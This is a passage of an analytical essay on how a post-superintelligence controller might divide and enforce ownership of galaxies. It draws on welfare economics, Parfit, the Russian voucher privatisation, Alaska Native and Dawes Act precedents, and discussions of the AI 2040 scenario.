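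The nightwatchman might do better to study the person making the demand. Alice gets nothing from mistreating animals except the effect on Bob. The nightwatchman could decline to enforce any commitment to act against one's own interests if somebody else refuses a demand. That rule needs no information about Bob, and it would take away Alice's easiest way to make her threat credible. But she could still make it credible by first developing a taste for cruelty, or by building a machine that carries it out automatically. The rule would also deny enforcement to a colony that promised to fight invaders unless they left, even if fighting would ruin it. The rule seems worth having as a default, with exceptions for self-defence, but people would then argue about who was defending themselves.

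### Policing Prude and Lewd

Enforcement can damage what it is meant to protect. Sen made this point about the contract in which Prude reads the novel so that Lewd won't, imagining a policeman who calls on Prude to ask about his reading. The visit would prove little, because Prude could turn the pages without reading them. The philosopher John Holbo objected in *Lewd and Prude* (2009) that people who use their freedom to make odd contracts are still free.

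A commenter on the post, dsquared, thought Holbo had forgotten that the state backs contracts with force. If Lewd picks up the book a week later, the state will order him to pay a penalty, imprison him if he refuses, and ultimately kill him if he keeps resisting. Another commenter, Rich Puchalsky, replied that the story makes sense only as an informal agreement between friends. Holbo accepted that liberal states will enforce some stupid contracts, but thought they could rule out others, such as selling oneself into slavery, without much inconsistency.

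Puchalsky's suggestion works for people who trust each other, and some moral trades will always happen that way. Strangers in different galaxies are less likely to trust each other. If they rely on a nightwatchman, it will stop Lewd from opening the book, whereas dsquared's state punishes him afterward. To hold Prude to his side of the trade, the nightwatchman will have to know what he is thinking.

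Consent may not be enough to make this acceptable. Basu shows that contracts that are harmless individually can do harm in large numbers. His main example is a job that requires workers to accept sexual harassment. One such contract might make no noticeable difference to anybody else, but if many people sign, workers who refuse can end up worse off. Everyone might then be better off under a ban, even though each would sign if the law allowed it.

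Contracts that open a person's mind to inspection could work the same way. The first few people to sign would harm no one, but once most people had signed, anyone who refused would seem to have something to hide and might find no one willing to trade with them.

The problem is worst when the trade is about freedom. Suppose an owner who values freedom pays a neighbour who values pleasure to make the neighbour's society freer. The nightwatchman would have to watch that society constantly and overrule its leaders whenever they tightened their control. Its people would live under an enforcer they had not chosen and could never remove.

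## Preferences, owners and holdings that change over time

A nightwatchman that enforces a contract for a million years will deal with people who have changed a great deal since they signed it, and with many who never signed anything. The welfare theorems rely on conditions that a controller handing out galaxies can't count on. In the version Arrow and Debreu worked out in the 1950s, a star in the year 3000 is a different good from the same star today, every such good has a price, and everybody trades once, at the start. Afterwards they only deliver what they promised. The list of people is complete on the first day, and each of them already knows what they will want on every later day.

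### Whose values a contract should serve

Group A traded its 45 far units for B's 5 near ones because it valued a near unit ten times as much as a far one. Suppose that after several centuries of reflection A decides that location doesn't matter and values every unit at 1, as B always has. A's 10 near units are now worth 10 to it, whereas its original holdings would have been worth 50. The division is still Pareto efficient, and A can't bargain its way back because any unit it recovers is a unit that B loses.

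The damage depends on how much A foresaw. If A had known there was an even chance of changing its mind, a near unit would have been worth only 5.5 to it on average, so it would have refused to give up 9 far units for one. It could also have made the same swap on the condition that it could reverse it later.

| Arrangement | A, if its values stay | A, if they change | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
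| No trade | 95 | 50 | 72.5 | 50 |
| Binding trade at 9 | 100 | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Same trade, reversible | 100 | 50 | 75 | 70 |

With the right to reverse, both groups expect to do better than without any trade. Nobody has to look inside A's mind to check that the change is real, because an A that still loved near units would lose by going back from 100 to 95. (This stops working if prices move. If near units became cheap, an unchanged A would reverse the old deal and buy them again for less.)

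The averages treat A's present and later values as equally important, and A may not accept that. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent and tells her that, if he ever asks, she should regard him as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man, because he is no longer there to release her from it.

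In another of Parfit's cases, by contrast, a man of ninety who deserves his Nobel Peace Prize confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit suggests that the old man may not deserve punishment, because so little connects him to his younger self. If time weakens responsibility for a crime, it could also weaken a promise, and a contract between galaxies may last a million times longer than those seventy years.

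It probably matters who else relied on the promise. The peasants expected the land, and B may have built something on A's old holdings. A vow that served only the ideals of the person who made it is less binding on a later self who has thought harder. But the Russian's wife must also judge whether her husband has learned something or merely grown comfortable, and a nightwatchman would have to make the same judgment about every long contract it enforced.

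Moral trades are also awkward because they depend on the parties continuing to disagree. Suppose that after ten years Paul comes to agree with Victoria about animals. He would now give up meat without anything in return, so she is paying for something she would get anyway, and he has good reason to hold her to the deal for the sake of the poor. If she instead stops caring about animals, Paul is going without meat because of a view that neither of them holds.

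### People who arrive after the shares are gone

Suppose the controller gives equal shares to a million people, and a thousand years later there are ten billion. The newcomers own only what somebody chose to give them. Because their labour is worthless, they depend on a million owners as everyone once depended on the controller. The outcome can still be Pareto efficient, because anything more they received would have to come from an owner.

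Free exchange can be inefficient when generations continue forever. In a simplified version of an example that Paul Samuelson published in 1958, each person lives for two periods and has one unit of food when young, which spoils, and none when old. The young won't feed the old, who have nothing to offer, so everybody goes hungry in old age. If each young person gave half a unit to an elder, everyone would have half a unit in both periods, and the first elders would get theirs without having given anything. Markets don't produce this outcome, because each giver would have to be repaid by somebody not yet born. The proof of the first welfare theorem fails here because the total value of goods over endless time need not be finite. The reachable universe is finite, so a chain of gifts would have to end with somebody who gives and gets nothing back. Samuelson's problem therefore probably matters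 less for allocating galaxies than the fact that newcomers start with nothing.

The United States met that problem when it settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971. Congress transferred about 44 million acres and nearly a billion dollars to new corporations, and gave shares in them to Alaska Natives who were alive on 18 December of that year. Children born later did not get shares automatically, though they could inherit them or receive them as gifts. Some corporations have since voted to issue new shares, which dilutes the existing ones.

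Dilution is far more dangerous when minds run on computers. Suppose 10,000 people hold equal claims and every new mind receives an equal claim too. If one of them makes 9,999 copies of herself, she and her copies together hold just over half of everything. A reader raised this objection to a plan for later handouts in *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong essay. Its author proposed counting all the copies of a person as one owner, but thought that forcing other kinds of offspring to share their creator's values would violate the offspring's rights.

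The patch works when the copies are made, but after a thousand years apart they will be as different as cousins. A copy-maker could also alter each one slightly so that none was strictly a copy. Perrier points out that when agents can copy, merge and split, comparing welfare before and after requires a rule about what counts as the same agent. Markets do not supply such a rule. A group can also increase its share under a per-head rule without coercion or copying. If a group that makes up 1 percent of the population doubles every century while the rest stay level, and its children mostly keep its values, it will be about 91 percent of the population after ten centuries.

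The controller could instead make parents and copy-makers provide for new minds out of their own shares. That removes the reward for multiplying and leaves other owners' holdings secure. But the child of someone who has sold everything would get nothing, through no choice of its own. Requiring a minimum settlement for each new mind would help, though someone would have to set the amount and check that nobody created minds in secret. The nightwatchman might already have to monitor the creation of superintelligent AIs, so these checks would extend that job.

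### How patience concentrates ownership

Shares would also diverge among people who never changed their minds, had no children and made no mistakes. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey expected that if some families discounted the future less than others, society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose each owner gets satisfaction ln c from consuming c in a year, and multiplies the satisfaction of each later year by a further factor β. With complete markets, meaning that people can buy and sell claims on every future year, an owner chooses consumption so that

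βᵗ / c(t) = λ·p(t),

where p(t) is the price of consumption in year t and λ is the value to that owner of a slightly larger budget. Dividing a patient owner's equation by an impatient one's makes the price cancel. The ratio of their consumption is therefore

c_P(t) / c_I(t) = [c_P(0) / c_I(0)] × (β_P / β_I)ᵗ.

If two owners start with equal consumption and have annual discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the ratio of their consumption rises by about 1 percent a year. After 1,000 years it is about 26,000 to 1.

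A controller would equalise endowments rather than first-year consumption, so the two owners would consume different amounts from the start. With these preferences, an owner spends a fraction 1 − β of remaining wealth each year, which is 1 percent for the patient owner and 2 percent for the impatient one. The impatient owner therefore consumes twice as much at first, but the patient one catches up after about 68 years and consumes about 13,000 times as much after a thousand. If the gap in discount rates were a hundred times smaller, a similar divergence would take a hundred times as long, but 100,000 years is still much less than the time light takes to reach Andromeda.

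The impatient owner wanted early consumption and got it, which is one of the gains exchange is supposed to deliver, so none of this is a market failure. Dworkin's test, that shares may reflect people's ambitions but not their bad luck, would permit the gap between the two original owners but not the gap between their heirs. If the owners live for a thousand years, Parfit would also doubt that the test permits the gap between their later selves.

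In 1980 the economist Robert Becker proved a version of Ramsey's conjecture for households that cannot borrow against their future wages. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. Capable AI eliminates those wages, but a yearly income that its owner could neither sell nor borrow against would replace them as an income floor.

Patience can favour good values or bad ones. People who want flourishing societies in distant galaxies are probably more patient than people who want a comfortable life now. But people who want a billion shrines may be just as patient, and an AI instructed only to accumulate could be more patient than either group. *Dos Capital* argues that AIs would also earn the best returns, so if the law lets them own capital, they will end up with all of it. An extra percentage point of annual return compounds just as an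 extra point of patience does, so recipients with poor advisers could lose ground just as quickly, even if they were patient.

### Selling a galaxy too soon

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) contains one of the few published descriptions of such gifts in use. In its main story, Plan A, which is presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. An epilogue and a supplement describe the division of space. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the team kept this material out of the main text because it feared that policymakers in Washington would balk at auctions of galaxies.

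According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue*, the epilogue distributes claims on space broadly and then lets people sell them. Because buyers can pay with assets on Earth, control passes to those who were already wealthy, and their advantage becomes permanent. Everyone else is rich by 2026 standards, and the epilogue presents the inequality as a tolerable cost of an otherwise wonderful outcome. It also describes a plan to reserve 10 percent of resources for people who behaved altruistically. The supplement mentions a waiting period before people may sell and calls it somewhat paternalistic.

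According to the essay, the loss is much larger than it looks because it shortens the seller's life. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times the *negentropy* of one, meaning the capacity to power useful processes, including thought and experience, before everything runs down. Someone who sold all but one galaxy would therefore live about a thousandth as long as a buyer who ended up with a thousand. The benefit of a bigger mansion soon levels off, but it isn't obvious that the benefit of more years does.

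If this is right, it affects the whole argument from moral trade. Forethought's model, in which the bodhisattvas end up with half the distant galaxies, relies on nearly everyone else being an easygoer who doesn't want them. Suppose that on reflection even one person in a hundred wants to live as long as physics allows. Those people would compete for the galaxies, and with one bodhisattva in 10,000 people, the bodhisattvas' share would fall from half to about 1 percent. Early sales would help the bodhisattvas because the sellers had not yet worked out what they wanted. A rule that gave people time to reflect would protect the sellers but could wipe out most of the correct view's gains from trade.

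One reader of *AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario's announcement on the Alignment Forum, doubted that mass selling would happen. Everyone would receive on average about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and the reader suspected that all the money on Earth could persuade at most a small minority to sell. Buyers' money is indeed limited. If the would-be buyers own a tenth of the world's wealth and spend all of it, the sellers' wealth rises on average by only a ninth, which would deter anyone who cared even moderately about their claim. But people who don't care will sell at whatever price the market offers, so for them a shortage of buyers lowers the price more than the number of sales.

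*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* compares the scheme to Russia's voucher privatisation. From October 1992, every Russian citizen could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, and about 144 million people did. They could use it to bid for shares in state companies, put it in an investment fund, or sell it. By the time the programme ended in mid-1994, it had privatised about 15,000 medium and large firms. Vouchers traded for roughly $5 to $20. In *Privatizing Russia* (1995), Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who had helped to design the programme, calculated that all of Russian industry was worth under $12 billion at the auction prices. The gas company Gazprom was worth about $250 million at those prices, and around $40 billion on the stock market by 1997. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky estimated in 2005 that 22 private owners controlled some 40 percent of sales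 in the industries covered by their study.

Cheap voucher sales only partly explain why ownership became concentrated. In most firms, managers and workers chose an option that let them buy 51 percent of the shares at prices that inflation had made trivial. Some of the largest fortunes came from the "loans for shares" auctions of 1995, in which banks obtained stakes that the state had kept. One bank paid $159 million for 45 percent of the oil company Yukos in an auction that it had helped to run. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented the insider purchases or the auctions. For a controller, who runs the market matters at least as much as who is allowed to sell in it.

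Vouchers were also cheap because consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992 and many families needed cash. Recipients in Plan A would not be under that pressure, since Astral Codex Ten reports a citizen's dividend that reaches $1.6 million per person in 2035. Buyers also feared that a later Russian government would take the companies back, and that fear would be stronger if a single controller could cancel every title. Sellers would then get less for their holdings, and buyers who correctly bet that the controller would keep its word would make enormous profits.

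A more basic difference is that concentration in the epilogue starts from unequal wealth on Earth. A controller that already owned nearly everything could distribute that wealth equally too, so there would be no rich buyers at the start. Ownership would still concentrate, but more slowly, as some owners proved more patient, got better advice or grew faster in number.

Another comment on the LessWrong essay warned that inequality reinforces itself past a certain point, because the rich can pay for laws that transfer still more to them. The essay adds that people who expect their holdings at a certain date to become permanent will grab what they can before then, cutting corners on safety if necessary. The supplement makes a similar point about bargaining power. Equal gifts from a controller would weaken the incentive to grab, provided people believed the gifts would be equal.

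### Persuasion in place of payment

Traders could also deliberately change one another's preferences. Annie wants galaxies full of shrines to her deity. She can buy a galaxy from an easygoer, or she can persuade the easygoer to worship her deity and build the shrines himself. If persuasion costs a tenth of the price of a galaxy, she can get ten times as many galaxies of shrines by converting owners as by buying from them. With their new values, the converts are delighted with the result, and an economist who checked it for missed trades would find none, even though the converts received nothing that they originally valued.

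Perrier calls such an effect a *manipulation externality*. One party's action alters the process that turns another person's experience into preferences. The alteration counts if it changes which affordable options the person would prefer to the one the plan intended for them, and if no price, compensation or rule covers it. Unlike an ordinary externality, which changes how well people do, a manipulation externality changes the standard by which their well-being is measured.

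Perrier's version of the second welfare theorem lists what must hold before a planner can certify that prices, transfers and rights will bring about a chosen efficient outcome:

1. Prices that support the outcome must exist, as they did in the geometric proof with convex sets.
2. It must be settled who counts as having welfare, by a rule that gives the same answer in every relevant setting.
3. Rights that no quantity of goods could replace must have direct protection.
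4. If an AI system has several conflicting sets of preferences and moves between them with its circumstances, there must be a stable, publicly checkable rule for which set counts.
5. Between the transfers and the trading, nobody may impose a manipulation externality that matters to the outcome.
6. Copying, merging and self-modification must make no difference to the outcome, or have a price, or be subject to rules.
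7. The authorities must be able to tell the intended outcome from one that only looks like it.

The conditions are necessary for the standard method of proof, but Perrier doesn't claim that they are sufficient or that no other method could work. One condition is easier to meet when there are very many small participants. Perrier shows that their lumpy wants, such as a wish for one whole undisturbed galaxy, then average out, so the supporting prices can still exist. With only a handful of blocs, such wants would not average out.

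A controller that only hands out equal budgets and lets people trade isn't aiming at a particular outcome, so it can ignore some of the list, but not manipulation. The first theorem takes preferences as given, so Annie's conversions would count as efficient. Under Perrier's timetable, people would also need protection from manipulation only briefly, between receiving their transfers and trading. Owners of galaxies would keep trading for as long as they existed, so the protection would have to be permanent.

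It is hard to forbid manipulation without forbidding argument. Perrier treats a change of mind as harmless if it comes from the person's own "admissible" learning or from public information, and most of the difficulty is in defining "admissible". Annie may sincerely believe that she is telling people the truth, and moral progress has usually come from people persuading each other. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, readers noted that the scenario bans slavery and torture, and one thought that a rule against brainwashing would be harder to write. In reply to a related doubt about how to define torture, a member of the team hoped that AIs would be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems, but conceded that making them that good may be very difficult.

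Owners could protect themselves by having their own AI screen what reaches them. Another reader described a drawback: once people can tell an assistant to keep them faithful to a creed, somebody among billions of believers will, and others will copy them to prove their loyalty. A galaxy run this way would be safe from Annie but also closed to every good argument. A less worried participant expected few settlers to want this, and would be surprised if any dogma survived unchanged for more than a few thousand years. That seems a fair reading of history, but people in the past had no assistants that could hold them to a creed indefinitely. The same participant suggested a general rule against permanent commitments by people who don't have some idea of what they are giving up.

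### What the safeguards would block

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* prefers the bluntest remedy, an *inalienable* share that its holder may not sell, pledge as collateral or lease for a thousand years. The essay cites bans on organ sales and the US rule that people cannot assign their Social Security benefits to others. Making every holding inalienable would prevent most of the gains from trade that the controller was trying to recover, since the bodhisattvas got nearly all their galaxies by buying them. The essay replies that people would find some use for their shares, perhaps mining them and sending the output home, but many galaxies are so far away that nothing sent back would ever arrive.

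A partial ban gives up much less of the gains from trade. If only a tenth of every share were inalienable, the bodhisattvas would still end up with about 45 percent. Everyone else would keep a tenth of the lifespan they might later want, and heirs would have something to inherit. A floor like this could also serve the same purpose as wages in Becker's model.

Even then, the boundary would be hard to enforce, because a moral trade is often a payment for using one's own property differently. Annie could pay an easygoer to cover his galaxy with shrines while he kept the title. A law that allowed this would effectively let him sell the galaxy, but a law that banned it would also stop Victoria from paying Paul to give up meat. It may be enough to cap how long such promises can last, so that the holder is free again at regular intervals.

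Waiting periods block fewer trades, and they would lose little of the distant resources. Ord has estimated that the expansion of the universe puts about one in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so a thousand-year wait would lose roughly one in five million. Probes could leave during the wait anyway. Waiting periods do more harm by blocking deals that depend on people not yet knowing something. Ava and Ben, for example, agreed to pay each other according to what reflection showed about moral realism, and after reflecting, one of them would refuse the deal. Such insurance would need an exemption from the waiting period, with a cap on how much anyone could stake.

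How a waiting period ends seems to matter more than how long it lasts. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the US government split tribal land into individual allotments and at first barred their owners from selling for 25 years. Congress later allowed earlier release. By 1934 about 27 million acres, or about two thirds of the allotted land, had passed out of Native ownership. In Alaska, the Native corporation shares created in 1971 were to become saleable after 20 years. Before that date, Congress extended the restriction indefinitely, unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. A controller could copy that default, so that sales begin only after owners vote to allow them, and not on a fixed day when speculators are better prepared than most owners.

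Releasing resources in stages would deal better with newcomers, because each round could include everyone alive at the time. The supplement to *AI 2040*, as the LessWrong essay reports it, suggests giving out 10 percent of resources now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on. The essay itself proposes allocating everything within 1,000 light-years first and each further shell of 1,000 light-years later. The first shell would contain perhaps ten million stars, about one in ten thousand of those in the Milky Way. Under this plan people would receive near resources long before far ones, which would hinder the exchange of near for far that offered the largest gains. Percentage slices would allow that exchange if each contained both near and far resources.

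Either design protects people only if they can't sell their place in later rounds. With complete markets, impatient owners would borrow against their future tranches on the first day. Later rounds also need to correct for how people used the earlier ones, as the essay acknowledges, because those who had used their resources to make themselves smarter would win any open contest.

The main drawback of staging is that it makes the shares less secure. Whoever holds the unreleased 90 percent is still effectively the dominant controller, and recipients would have reason to please it. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* describes a more encouraging precedent. Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on definitive agreements opened after five years, and these came into force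 four years later. The temporary start helped to bring other countries in. But those countries could have stayed out, and recipients of a controller's gifts would have no such leverage when the interim terms expired, unless the controller had fixed in advance that the reserve would be divided equally among them if no other agreement was reached.

Contracts that people can reopen would spare A most of its regret, and would also help if Victoria and Paul came to agree. But they block trades in which one side must commit a great deal early. If A may take its far units back in a thousand years, B will build nothing there that it can't remove. Earl would be foolish to run hedonium for a million years in exchange for copies that Andy could decide to stop running. The parties might agree on a right to reverse that lapses as the other side invests, or one that provides compensation instead of returning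 the original property. A warning would block no trades. One participant in the *AI 2040 Plan A* discussion suggested that people's AIs should warn them whenever they would certainly come to wish they had been warned. This would greatly help someone about to sell a galaxy for a holiday, but it would help A less, because nobody could have predicted A's change of heart with certainty.

A right of reversal also needs a limit. Once B has settled the far units, the people living there have their own values and claims, and they took no part in the swap. A's later self may have a real grievance about the bargain its earlier self made, but by then the burden of undoing it would fall on people who owe A nothing.
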